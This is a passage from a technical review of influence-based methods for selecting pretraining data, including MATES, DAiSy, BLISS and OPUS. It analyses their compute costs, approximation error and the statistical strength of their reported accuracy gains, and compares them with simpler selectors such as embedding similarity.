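5. Every ten steps, a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) recalculates w from all the labels so far, giving older ones less weight.

At the default setting, a label loses half its weight after about 2,800 training steps. The scorer therefore adapts continuously, while Fan and Jaggi's rerun of MATES updated its predictor only every 32,000 steps.

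The labels account for how AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient. The method rescales the reference gradient once and stores it as V, rather than rescaling every document's gradient. Each token's contribution in a linear layer is then b · (Va), where a is the layer's input. Computing this takes a third as many operations as training the layer. Over the whole model, it adds 19.9% to a step, or 5.0% on average when only one step in four produces labels. Recalculating V every 200 steps adds another 0.6%, for a total of 5.6%. The scorer adds negligible compute because it needs only one short dot product per document.

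The increase in running time was larger. At 124 million parameters, DAiSy made each step 17% slower with a window of 4 batches and 51% slower with a window of 64. A baseline that ranked documents by fixed embedding similarity was 14% and 51% slower at the same window sizes, so most of the slowdown came from loading and packing candidates. At 720 million parameters, DAiSy's overhead fell to 6% and 12%.

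None of these figures includes the computation for the embeddings. XLM-RoBERTa-base, which has the same number and width of layers as BERT-base, would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to process every candidate in full, with a window of 4 batches over the whole run. That is around 80% of the computation for training the 124-million-parameter model, though truncating long documents would reduce it. The MATES total in the same comparison includes a similar pass over the pool, so the comparison overstates DAiSy's advantage for a single run. But the embeddings don't depend on the language model, so researchers can reuse them in later runs, whereas a MATES predictor has to process the text again whenever its weights change.

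### What a first-order label leaves out

A probe measures a change in loss, whereas DAiSy's label estimates one from the slope at the current parameters. The estimate is fairly accurate for ordinary training steps. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that the relative error on GPT-2 was usually below 10% for first-order estimates and below 4% for second-order estimates. In GREATS, Wang and colleagues compared predicted and actual loss changes for different subsets of a batch at step 3,500. The first-order estimate correlated with the actual change, and including interactions between documents improved the correlation substantially.

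Leaving out a document's own curvature correction may do little harm, because a probe exaggerates that correction compared with training in a large batch (see the theory section). If a document will share a batch with hundreds of others, a first-order label could be closer to its effect in that batch than a measured single-document score.

Ignoring interactions is a more serious weakness, though MATES shares it. One remedy that Fan and Jaggi tested is to subtract a penalty from a document's score when its gradient points in the same direction as the optimiser's stored momentum. This penalises documents that would repeat what the model has just been learning, and it needs no extra pass through the model.

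The label also leaves out a new document's effect on Adam's running average of squared gradients, and it uses a reference gradient that can be up to 200 steps old. Converting the products to ranks removes their sign and size, so a label shows whether a document was better than the others in its batch but not whether it helped.

Apart from the approximation, MATES and DAiSy differ in which documents they label. MATES probes a random sample of text, while DAiSy normally gets labels only for documents its scorer has selected. If the scorer wrongly gives low scores to one kind of document, the model rarely trains on it, so DAiSy gets few labels that could correct the mistake. Including some randomly chosen documents in each batch would help, but it would weaken the selection.

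### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Another way to save computation is to measure influence on a smaller model, called a proxy. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models similarly. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four were the output of selection methods. They compared the models' losses on six test sets.

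The losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated strongly with those of the largest model across the ten datasets, although the proxy used 175 times less computation. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less, still tracked the largest model on four test sets but tracked it less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. On HellaSwag, the small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still showed which datasets would help the large model.

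Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for individual training examples, though only on image classifiers. They calculated TRAK scores on networks of different sizes and used them to predict how the largest network would respond to changes in its training set. On ImageNet, the linear datamodelling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the TRAK scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. A small network was therefore nearly as good as a large one for calculating TRAK scores, but both figures are low, so the experiment doesn't show that the TRAK scores are accurate.

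For language models, one experiment used DsDm scores from proxies with 125 million to 760 million parameters to select pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy gave much better results than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's computation. Selecting documents therefore seems to require a proxy closer in size to the large model than comparing whole datasets does.

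This evidence supports using small proxies to compare sources of text, but it is weaker support for using them in probes. Khaddaj and colleagues used losses from finished models and did not test one-step scores. The ten datasets also differed greatly from one another, which makes it easier for two models to rank them alike. Probe scores change considerably between checkpoints of a single MATES run, so a smaller model, which learns at a different pace, could rank individual documents quite differently.

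Probing everything would be impractical even with a proxy model. If the time per probe falls in proportion to model size, probing 122 million sequences with a 57-million-parameter model would take about 4,800 GPU-hours, six times as many as pretraining the 1-billion-parameter model requires. Researchers would still need a predictor to score most of the pool, and its errors would add to those from using a proxy.

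## Pretraining trials: what selection by measured influence gains

In full pretraining runs, MATES raised average accuracy by a little over one percentage point compared with random data. Larger gains have been reported for later methods, but the most recent comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing a reference set similar to the test data, and that selecting by a simple measure of text similarity achieves most of the benefit.

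### MATES compared with other selection methods

Yu and colleagues trained each model on about 25 billion tokens of C4 and tested it on nine tasks with no worked examples in the prompt. They tried random selection, LESS, DsDm and three methods that don't measure influence. DSIR picks text whose word patterns resemble Wikipedia's, SemDeDup removes passages that nearly duplicate others in meaning, and QuRating scores educational value with a model trained on GPT-3.5's judgments. The table gives average accuracy and the total computation for pretraining and selection, in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

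| Selection | Accuracy, 410M | Computation, 410M | Accuracy, 1B | Computation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 6.35 | 46.4 | 17.67 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 6.35 | 46.3 | 17.67 |
| LESS | 44.6 | 246.35 | – | – |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 10.72 | 46.7 | 22.04 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 26.35 | 46.9 | 37.67 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 7.81 | 47.1 | 19.13 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 8.11 | 47.5 | 19.97 |

MATES beat random selection by 1.3 points at 410 million parameters and by 1.1 points at 1 billion. It improved 17 of the 18 task scores; the exception was the score on the harder ARC questions at the smaller size. At 1 billion parameters, it matched the accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the total computation.

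Yu and colleagues emphasise that the gains are nearly double those of QuRating. SemDeDup is a tougher comparison because it takes about the same computation as MATES and gains 0.7 points at both sizes. Selecting by measured influence therefore gains 0.6 and 0.4 points more than removing near-duplicates. The two methods that approximate influence with gradients, LESS and DsDm, gain at most 0.4 points over random data and take more computation than MATES.

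Refreshing the scores seems to help. When Yu and colleagues selected data with a predictor trained at a single checkpoint, accuracy fell noticeably, especially early in pretraining. MATES also beat random selection at every selection rate they tried, from one sequence in 200 to one in two, but the lowest and highest rates worked less well.

### How certain the gain is

Yu and colleagues print an error of 1.3 or 1.4 points beside each average, which makes a gain of 1.3 points look like noise. But this figure is roughly the mean of the nine task errors, not the error of the average. For MATES at 410 million parameters, the task errors are 1.5, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.1, 0.9, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.28. Errors on different tasks partly cancel in an average. If they are independent, the error of the average is

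√(1.5² + 1.0² + … + 1.4²) / 9 = √16.5 / 9 ≈ 0.45

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.64, so the gains are 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors. Both models answer the same questions, which cancels some of the error, so the evidence is probably a little stronger than that.

However, both kinds of error reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs, and the published table has just one result per method. A different random seed could shift many tasks in the same direction, so even 17 improvements out of 18 could come from a lucky run.

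### Training on data chosen by the probes

In a full MATES run, the predictor chooses the data, so the run tests the predictor rather than the probes. To test the oracle more directly, Yu and colleagues took the 410-million-parameter model at step 40,000 and ran a 200-step decay stage on each of three data selections. The table shows average accuracy with zero and two worked examples in the prompt.

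| Data chosen by | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Data influence model | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| DsDm | 44.8 | 45.6 |

One would expect this order if measured influence is the better guide and the predictor approximates it well. Yu and colleagues say the probes beat DsDm because the probes use the current model and measure the effect of an actual training step instead of estimating it, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

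The differences are also small. By the calculation above, a gap of 0.8 points is about 1.3 standard errors, and a gap of 0.2 means very little. With two examples in the prompt, nearly half of the probes' lead over DsDm comes from one task, HellaSwag. The comparison has no random-data baseline, so it can't show how much any of the selections helped.

Such a short run is a fair test of immediate effects but a weaker test of whether they last. The learning rate falls to a sixteenth of its starting value over the 200 steps, and the model is evaluated immediately afterward. In the main run, thousands of steps on other text would follow, during which the model could forget what it had learned.

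A longer test would need far more probes. Even for these 200 steps, selecting one candidate in five without repeats requires 512,000 probes, more than three times as many as a full MATES run uses.

### Group-MATES on filtered text

C4 is only lightly cleaned, so a selection method has plenty of poor text to remove. Yu and colleagues tested Group-MATES, which also accounts for interactions between documents, on a harder corpus from the DCLM benchmark. The benchmark's developers had already cleaned this text with rules, removed duplicates and filtered it with a quality model. The score is average accuracy on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing and shown here on a scale of 100.

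| Selection | 412M model, 32.8 billion tokens | 1.4B model, 28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Quad | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier rates how educational a page is, and Quad is another influence-based method. Both did slightly worse than random selection with the larger model, so only Group-MATES and MATES improved on random selection at both model sizes.

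The advantage of Group-MATES over random data shrinks from 2.2 points in the smaller model to 1.2 in the larger one, or from 10% to 4% in relative terms. The 10% in the paper's abstract is the smaller model's result. Model size may not be the only cause, because the smaller model trained on about 80 tokens per parameter and the larger one on 20. The advantage of plain MATES hardly changes, from 0.9 points to 0.8.

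About half of the smaller model's gain from Group-MATES comes from the five symbolic problem-solving tasks, where its average score rose from 15.6 to 20.5. Its average on world knowledge fell slightly. The table includes no error estimates or repeated runs, so the difference between the two model sizes could be partly due to chance.

### BLISS: training a proxy for several steps

Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, argue that a one-step label misses the cumulative effect of selection, and replace it with the result of training a small proxy model. A second small network, the score model, gives every document a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The method then solves two nested problems:

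- The lower level trains the proxy on the weighted documents. A penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the main model, so that the two have similar data preferences.
- The upper level adjusts the score model so that the resulting proxy has a lower loss on LAMBADA.

Solving the upper level requires knowing how the reference loss would change if document x had slightly more weight and the proxy were trained to its new optimum. The formula for this change is −r · H⁻¹g, the influence function from the theory section before the change of sign, calculated on the proxy. BLISS therefore uses the formula that MATES moved away from, but to train a scorer instead of scoring each document separately.

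In practice, the calculation accounts for a shorter span of future training than the formula suggests. Hao and colleagues approximate the inverse-Hessian product with three gradient steps. If these start from zero, they produce only the first three terms of the series that connects a gradient product to an influence function. The proxy takes one training step per update of the score model in the 410-million-parameter experiment and five in the 1-billion-parameter experiment. However, the proxy still trains for a long time on the changing weights over the 3,000 updates in each round.

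The first 10,000 steps of each run use random data, and every later round uses the top-scoring 20% of a new part of C4. Hao and colleagues compared the results with MATES:

| Main model | Training tokens | MATES | BLISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 25 billion | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Pythia, 1B | 25 billion | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA, 0.5B | Three rounds | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 15 billion | 47.6 | 49.0 |

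BLISS and MATES used almost the same total computation at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Unlike MATES, BLISS doesn't use BERT, which was pretrained on outside text, so BLISS's gains can't come from that text.

The main result for BLISS is that it reached the final accuracy of MATES 1.7 times faster at 1 billion parameters. This speedup sounds larger than the 0.4-point difference in final accuracy because learning curves are nearly flat late in training, so a small difference in accuracy can correspond to thousands of steps. In the 2.8-billion-parameter run, for example, MATES gained only 0.2 points in its entire third round. The same explanation applies to the 43.3% figure for MATES.

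The clearest improvement at 1 billion parameters was on HellaSwag, where BLISS scored 47.8 and MATES 45.3, each with an error of 0.5. BLISS did worse on three of the nine tasks, including LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where it scored 2.9 points lower.

The largest experiment also gives some indication of how much scores vary between runs. After the first round, when both 2.8-billion-parameter models had trained only on random data, one scored 45.9 and the other 45.2. A standard deviation of about half a point between runs would often produce such a gap. If full MATES runs vary as much, the method's gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points are only about 1.8 and 1.6 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. One pair of models is little evidence, but it is enough to make the 0.2- and 0.4-point differences between BLISS and MATES uninformative.

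### OPUS: scoring candidates at every step

OPUS, by Wang and colleagues, estimates the benefit of each candidate just before the model trains on the batch. Let u be the document's gradient after the optimiser's rescaling, r the reference gradient, and G the sum of the rescaled gradients of documents already chosen for the batch. The score is

η · (u · r) − η² · (u · G)

The first term estimates, to first order, how much the document would lower the reference loss. The second penalises a document that pushes the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch. An exact penalty would include the Hessian of the reference loss, but OPUS replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in all directions. The method then draws documents at random, favouring those with higher scores, because the reference gradient comes from a small, noisy sample.

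Wang and colleagues report that OPUS beat random selection by an average of 2.2 points on ten benchmarks when training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large web corpus. They also report an eightfold saving in computation and better results than training on 200 billion tokens. As a reference set, they use pretraining documents that resemble the benchmarks' validation questions. OPUS is therefore targeted at the tests more directly than MATES is with LAMBADA, and the comparison with random selection doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this targeting.

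OPUS's reported overhead of less than 5% depends on scoring only the first 512 tokens of each candidate. Its GPT-2 models train on sequences of 6,144 or 24,576 tokens, so scoring is a small part of the work, but the score leaves out at least nine tenths of each sequence. In the DAiSy experiments, sequences are 2,048 tokens long, so the same 512 tokens are a quarter of each candidate, which helps explain the much larger slowdown there.

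### DAiSy at equal tokens and equal time

Fan and Jaggi ran the broadest comparison, which included MATES, OPUS and their own method, DAiSy, which uses a linear scorer. They trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The reference set contained questions and answers from the training sets of five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, SciQ and HellaSwag.

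The table gives results for the smaller model. Downstream loss is the loss on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, and FineWeb loss measures general text prediction. The window is the number of candidate tokens per token selected. The similarity method ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the average embedding of the reference set, without using the language model.

| Selection | Window | Downstream loss | FineWeb loss | GPU-hours |
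|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.521 | 2.887 | 28.8 |
| DSIR | – | 3.452 | 2.935 | 34.7 |
| MATES | 5 | 3.435 | 2.887 | 76.8 |
| Similarity | 4 | 3.321 | 3.000 | 32.8 |
| DAiSy | 4 | 3.299 | 3.001 | 33.7 |
| Similarity | 64 | 3.129 | 3.317 | 43.5 |
| DAiSy | 64 | 3.040 | 3.278 | 43.4 |

With the same number of training tokens, MATES lowers the downstream loss but does worse than the similarity method, which has a slightly smaller window and takes less than half the GPU time. MATES's average accuracy on eight tasks was 44.1, compared with 44.0 for random data. (These averages are calculated from the individual task scores because the averages printed in the paper don't match them.) MATES did not make the model any worse at predicting general web text.

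At equal GPU time, the result for MATES reverses, and it does worse than random selection. Random selection finished the run in 28.8 GPU-hours with a downstream loss of 3.519. After the same time, MATES had reached 3.573. OPUS had reached 3.625 because it had completed only about 39,000 of the 256,000 steps. Fan and Jaggi cite Kaddour and colleagues (2023), who found that gains from selecting batches during training largely disappear for Transformer language models once selection time is counted.

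This result may not apply to larger models, for which selection takes a smaller share of the total computation. Yu and colleagues report that MATES performs better at equal computation at 1 billion parameters.

DAiSy keeps its lead at equal GPU time. With a window of 4, it matched random selection's final downstream loss using 7.6 times fewer tokens in the small model and 4.7 times fewer in the larger one. Because DAiSy's steps are slower, it used about 6.5 and 4.4 times less GPU time, respectively. Including a proportional share of the computation for the embeddings, the reduction for the small model would still be roughly fourfold.

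Most of this benefit doesn't require influence scores. With a window of 4, similarity alone provides 90% of DAiSy's reduction in downstream loss in the small model and 84% in the larger one. With a window of 64, the shares are 82% and 88%. Fan and Jaggi trained each model once, so the smallest of these differences, 0.022 in loss, is the least certain. But DAiSy had the lower downstream loss in all six comparisons at windows of 4, 16 and 64, so a small real advantage is likely.

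### How much depends on the reference set

Selecting text for a few benchmarks made the models worse at other tasks. With DAiSy at a window of 64, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 33.8% to 30.7% in the small model and from 42.9% to 37.6% in the larger one. With the similarity method, it fell by 8 and 10 points, respectively.

To test a broader target, Fan and Jaggi replaced the benchmark questions with 721 web documents that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated highly. They also trained a model on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passes a lower threshold on the same classifier. This filter lowered the small model's downstream loss from 3.521 to 3.277. DAiSy reached 3.311 with a window of 4, 3.195 with a window of 16 and 3.150 with a window of 64, so it beat the filter only with the two larger windows, which gave it more candidates to choose from. The pattern was the same in the larger model.

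DAiSy's advantage also remained after instruction fine-tuning. With a window of 16 and the FineWeb-Edu target, the 720-million-parameter DAiSy model was 3.7 points ahead of the model trained on random data after five passes over the instruction examples. Its best average was only 0.4 points above that of the model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

A third reference set consisted of 976 ordinary FineWeb documents, spread evenly over 16 topics. With this target, the FineWeb loss rose from 2.887 to between 2.900 and 2.920, and downstream loss worsened too. Fan and Jaggi treat these runs as a negative control and conclude that selection can't add much when the target resembles what random sampling already provides. In these experiments, choosing the documents with the best immediate effect redirected learning towards a target but didn't make learning more efficient overall.

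Experiments in six languages had similar results. When the target was questions from multilingual benchmarks and the window was 16, about 80% of the text DAiSy selected was Chinese, and losses in the other five languages rose sharply. Highly rated web text was a better target and lowered downstream loss from 3.526 to 3.244. Training directly on a filtered corpus of such text gave a loss almost as low, 3.274, and a higher score on one of the two benchmarks.

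The gains from selection also depend on the size of the pool. They shrank considerably when Fan and Jaggi limited the pool to 10 billion tokens, few enough that even random selection repeated each document more than three times. At its default setting, DAiSy repeatedly selected a narrow set of relevant documents and overfitted. It recovered its advantage when the scorer forgot old labels much faster, which fits the finding that a document's influence falls once the model has learned from it.

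### Removing the documents with the highest scores

Selection trials add text that is expected to help, but an experiment can also remove text that is expected to cause an unwanted behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe such a removal experiment from IF-Guide, a method by Coalson and colleagues (2025) for reducing toxic output. IF-Guide used EK-FAC influence functions to find which documents made a 160-million-parameter Pythia model produce toxic text. The model was trained on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

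Leaving out the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21% and worsened LAMBADA results by 13%. The document scores were therefore a poor way to choose what to remove.

The unit of measurement was part of the problem. High scores came from common function words, isolated unusual tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries. During training, they penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of all tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

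This result came from influence functions, not probes, so it doesn't directly show that probe scores would fail in the same way. But a probe also gives a single score to a whole sequence of about a thousand tokens, so it can't show which part was responsible. Removal may also have had a weak effect because the model can learn much the same thing from the remaining toxic documents.

### Matched total cost

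Besides choosing data at random, developers who don't use influence scores could use a quality classifier, remove duplicates or train for longer. Matlin and colleagues therefore argue that attribution should have to beat selectors that need less computation when both are given the same total computation, "discovery included". That total covers producing the scores and any trial runs, and the other selectors may use an equal amount on extra training tokens or on testing different mixtures.

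The example protocol in Matlin and colleagues' appendix requires at least three training runs per method and evaluation on tasks not used in selection. It also limits side effects, for example to a 0.5-point drop in accuracy on other tasks and a 1% rise in perplexity. They accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat classifiers or perplexity filters under these conditions.

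None of the published trials meets this standard, but several allow a partial comparison with a simple selector:

| Trial | Simple selector | Advantage of influence-based selection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATES, 410M | SemDeDup | 0.6 points of accuracy | 4% more computation |
| MATES, 1B | SemDeDup | 0.4 points of accuracy | 4% more computation |
| Group-MATES, 1.4B | FineWeb-Edu classifier | 1.4 points on 22 tasks | Classifier's cost not listed |
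| MATES, 124M rerun | Similarity, window 4 | Loss worse by 0.114 | 2.3 times the GPU-hours |
| DAiSy, 124M | Similarity, window 64 | Loss better by 0.089 | Equal GPU-hours |
| DAiSy, 720M | Similarity, window 64 | Loss better by 0.046 | 3% more GPU-hours |

The two comparisons between DAiSy and similarity come closest to the requirement, because both methods use the same embeddings and take almost the same time. DAiSy wins both, but with only one run each and on the benchmarks that supplied its reference questions. It would also fail the limit on side effects when compared with random data. A 1% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.01 in loss, and DAiSy raised the FineWeb loss by 0.114 even with the smaller window. MATES would pass that limit, but its advantage over SemDeDup is too small to distinguish from noise.

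Comparing methods at equal compute also depends on how often a developer can reuse the scores. QuRating adds 20 × 10¹⁹ operations to a run, but its ratings don't depend on the model, so many later runs can reuse them. MATES adds about a tenth as much, but its scores apply to a single run. Matlin and colleagues therefore want attribution to identify a property of useful text that a classifier can recognise in a new corpus with little compute. None of the selection trials attempted this. The 2.8-billion-parameter BLISS experiment came closest by reusing data selected for a smaller model, but the data came from the same corpus and the experiment didn't identify what made the text useful.
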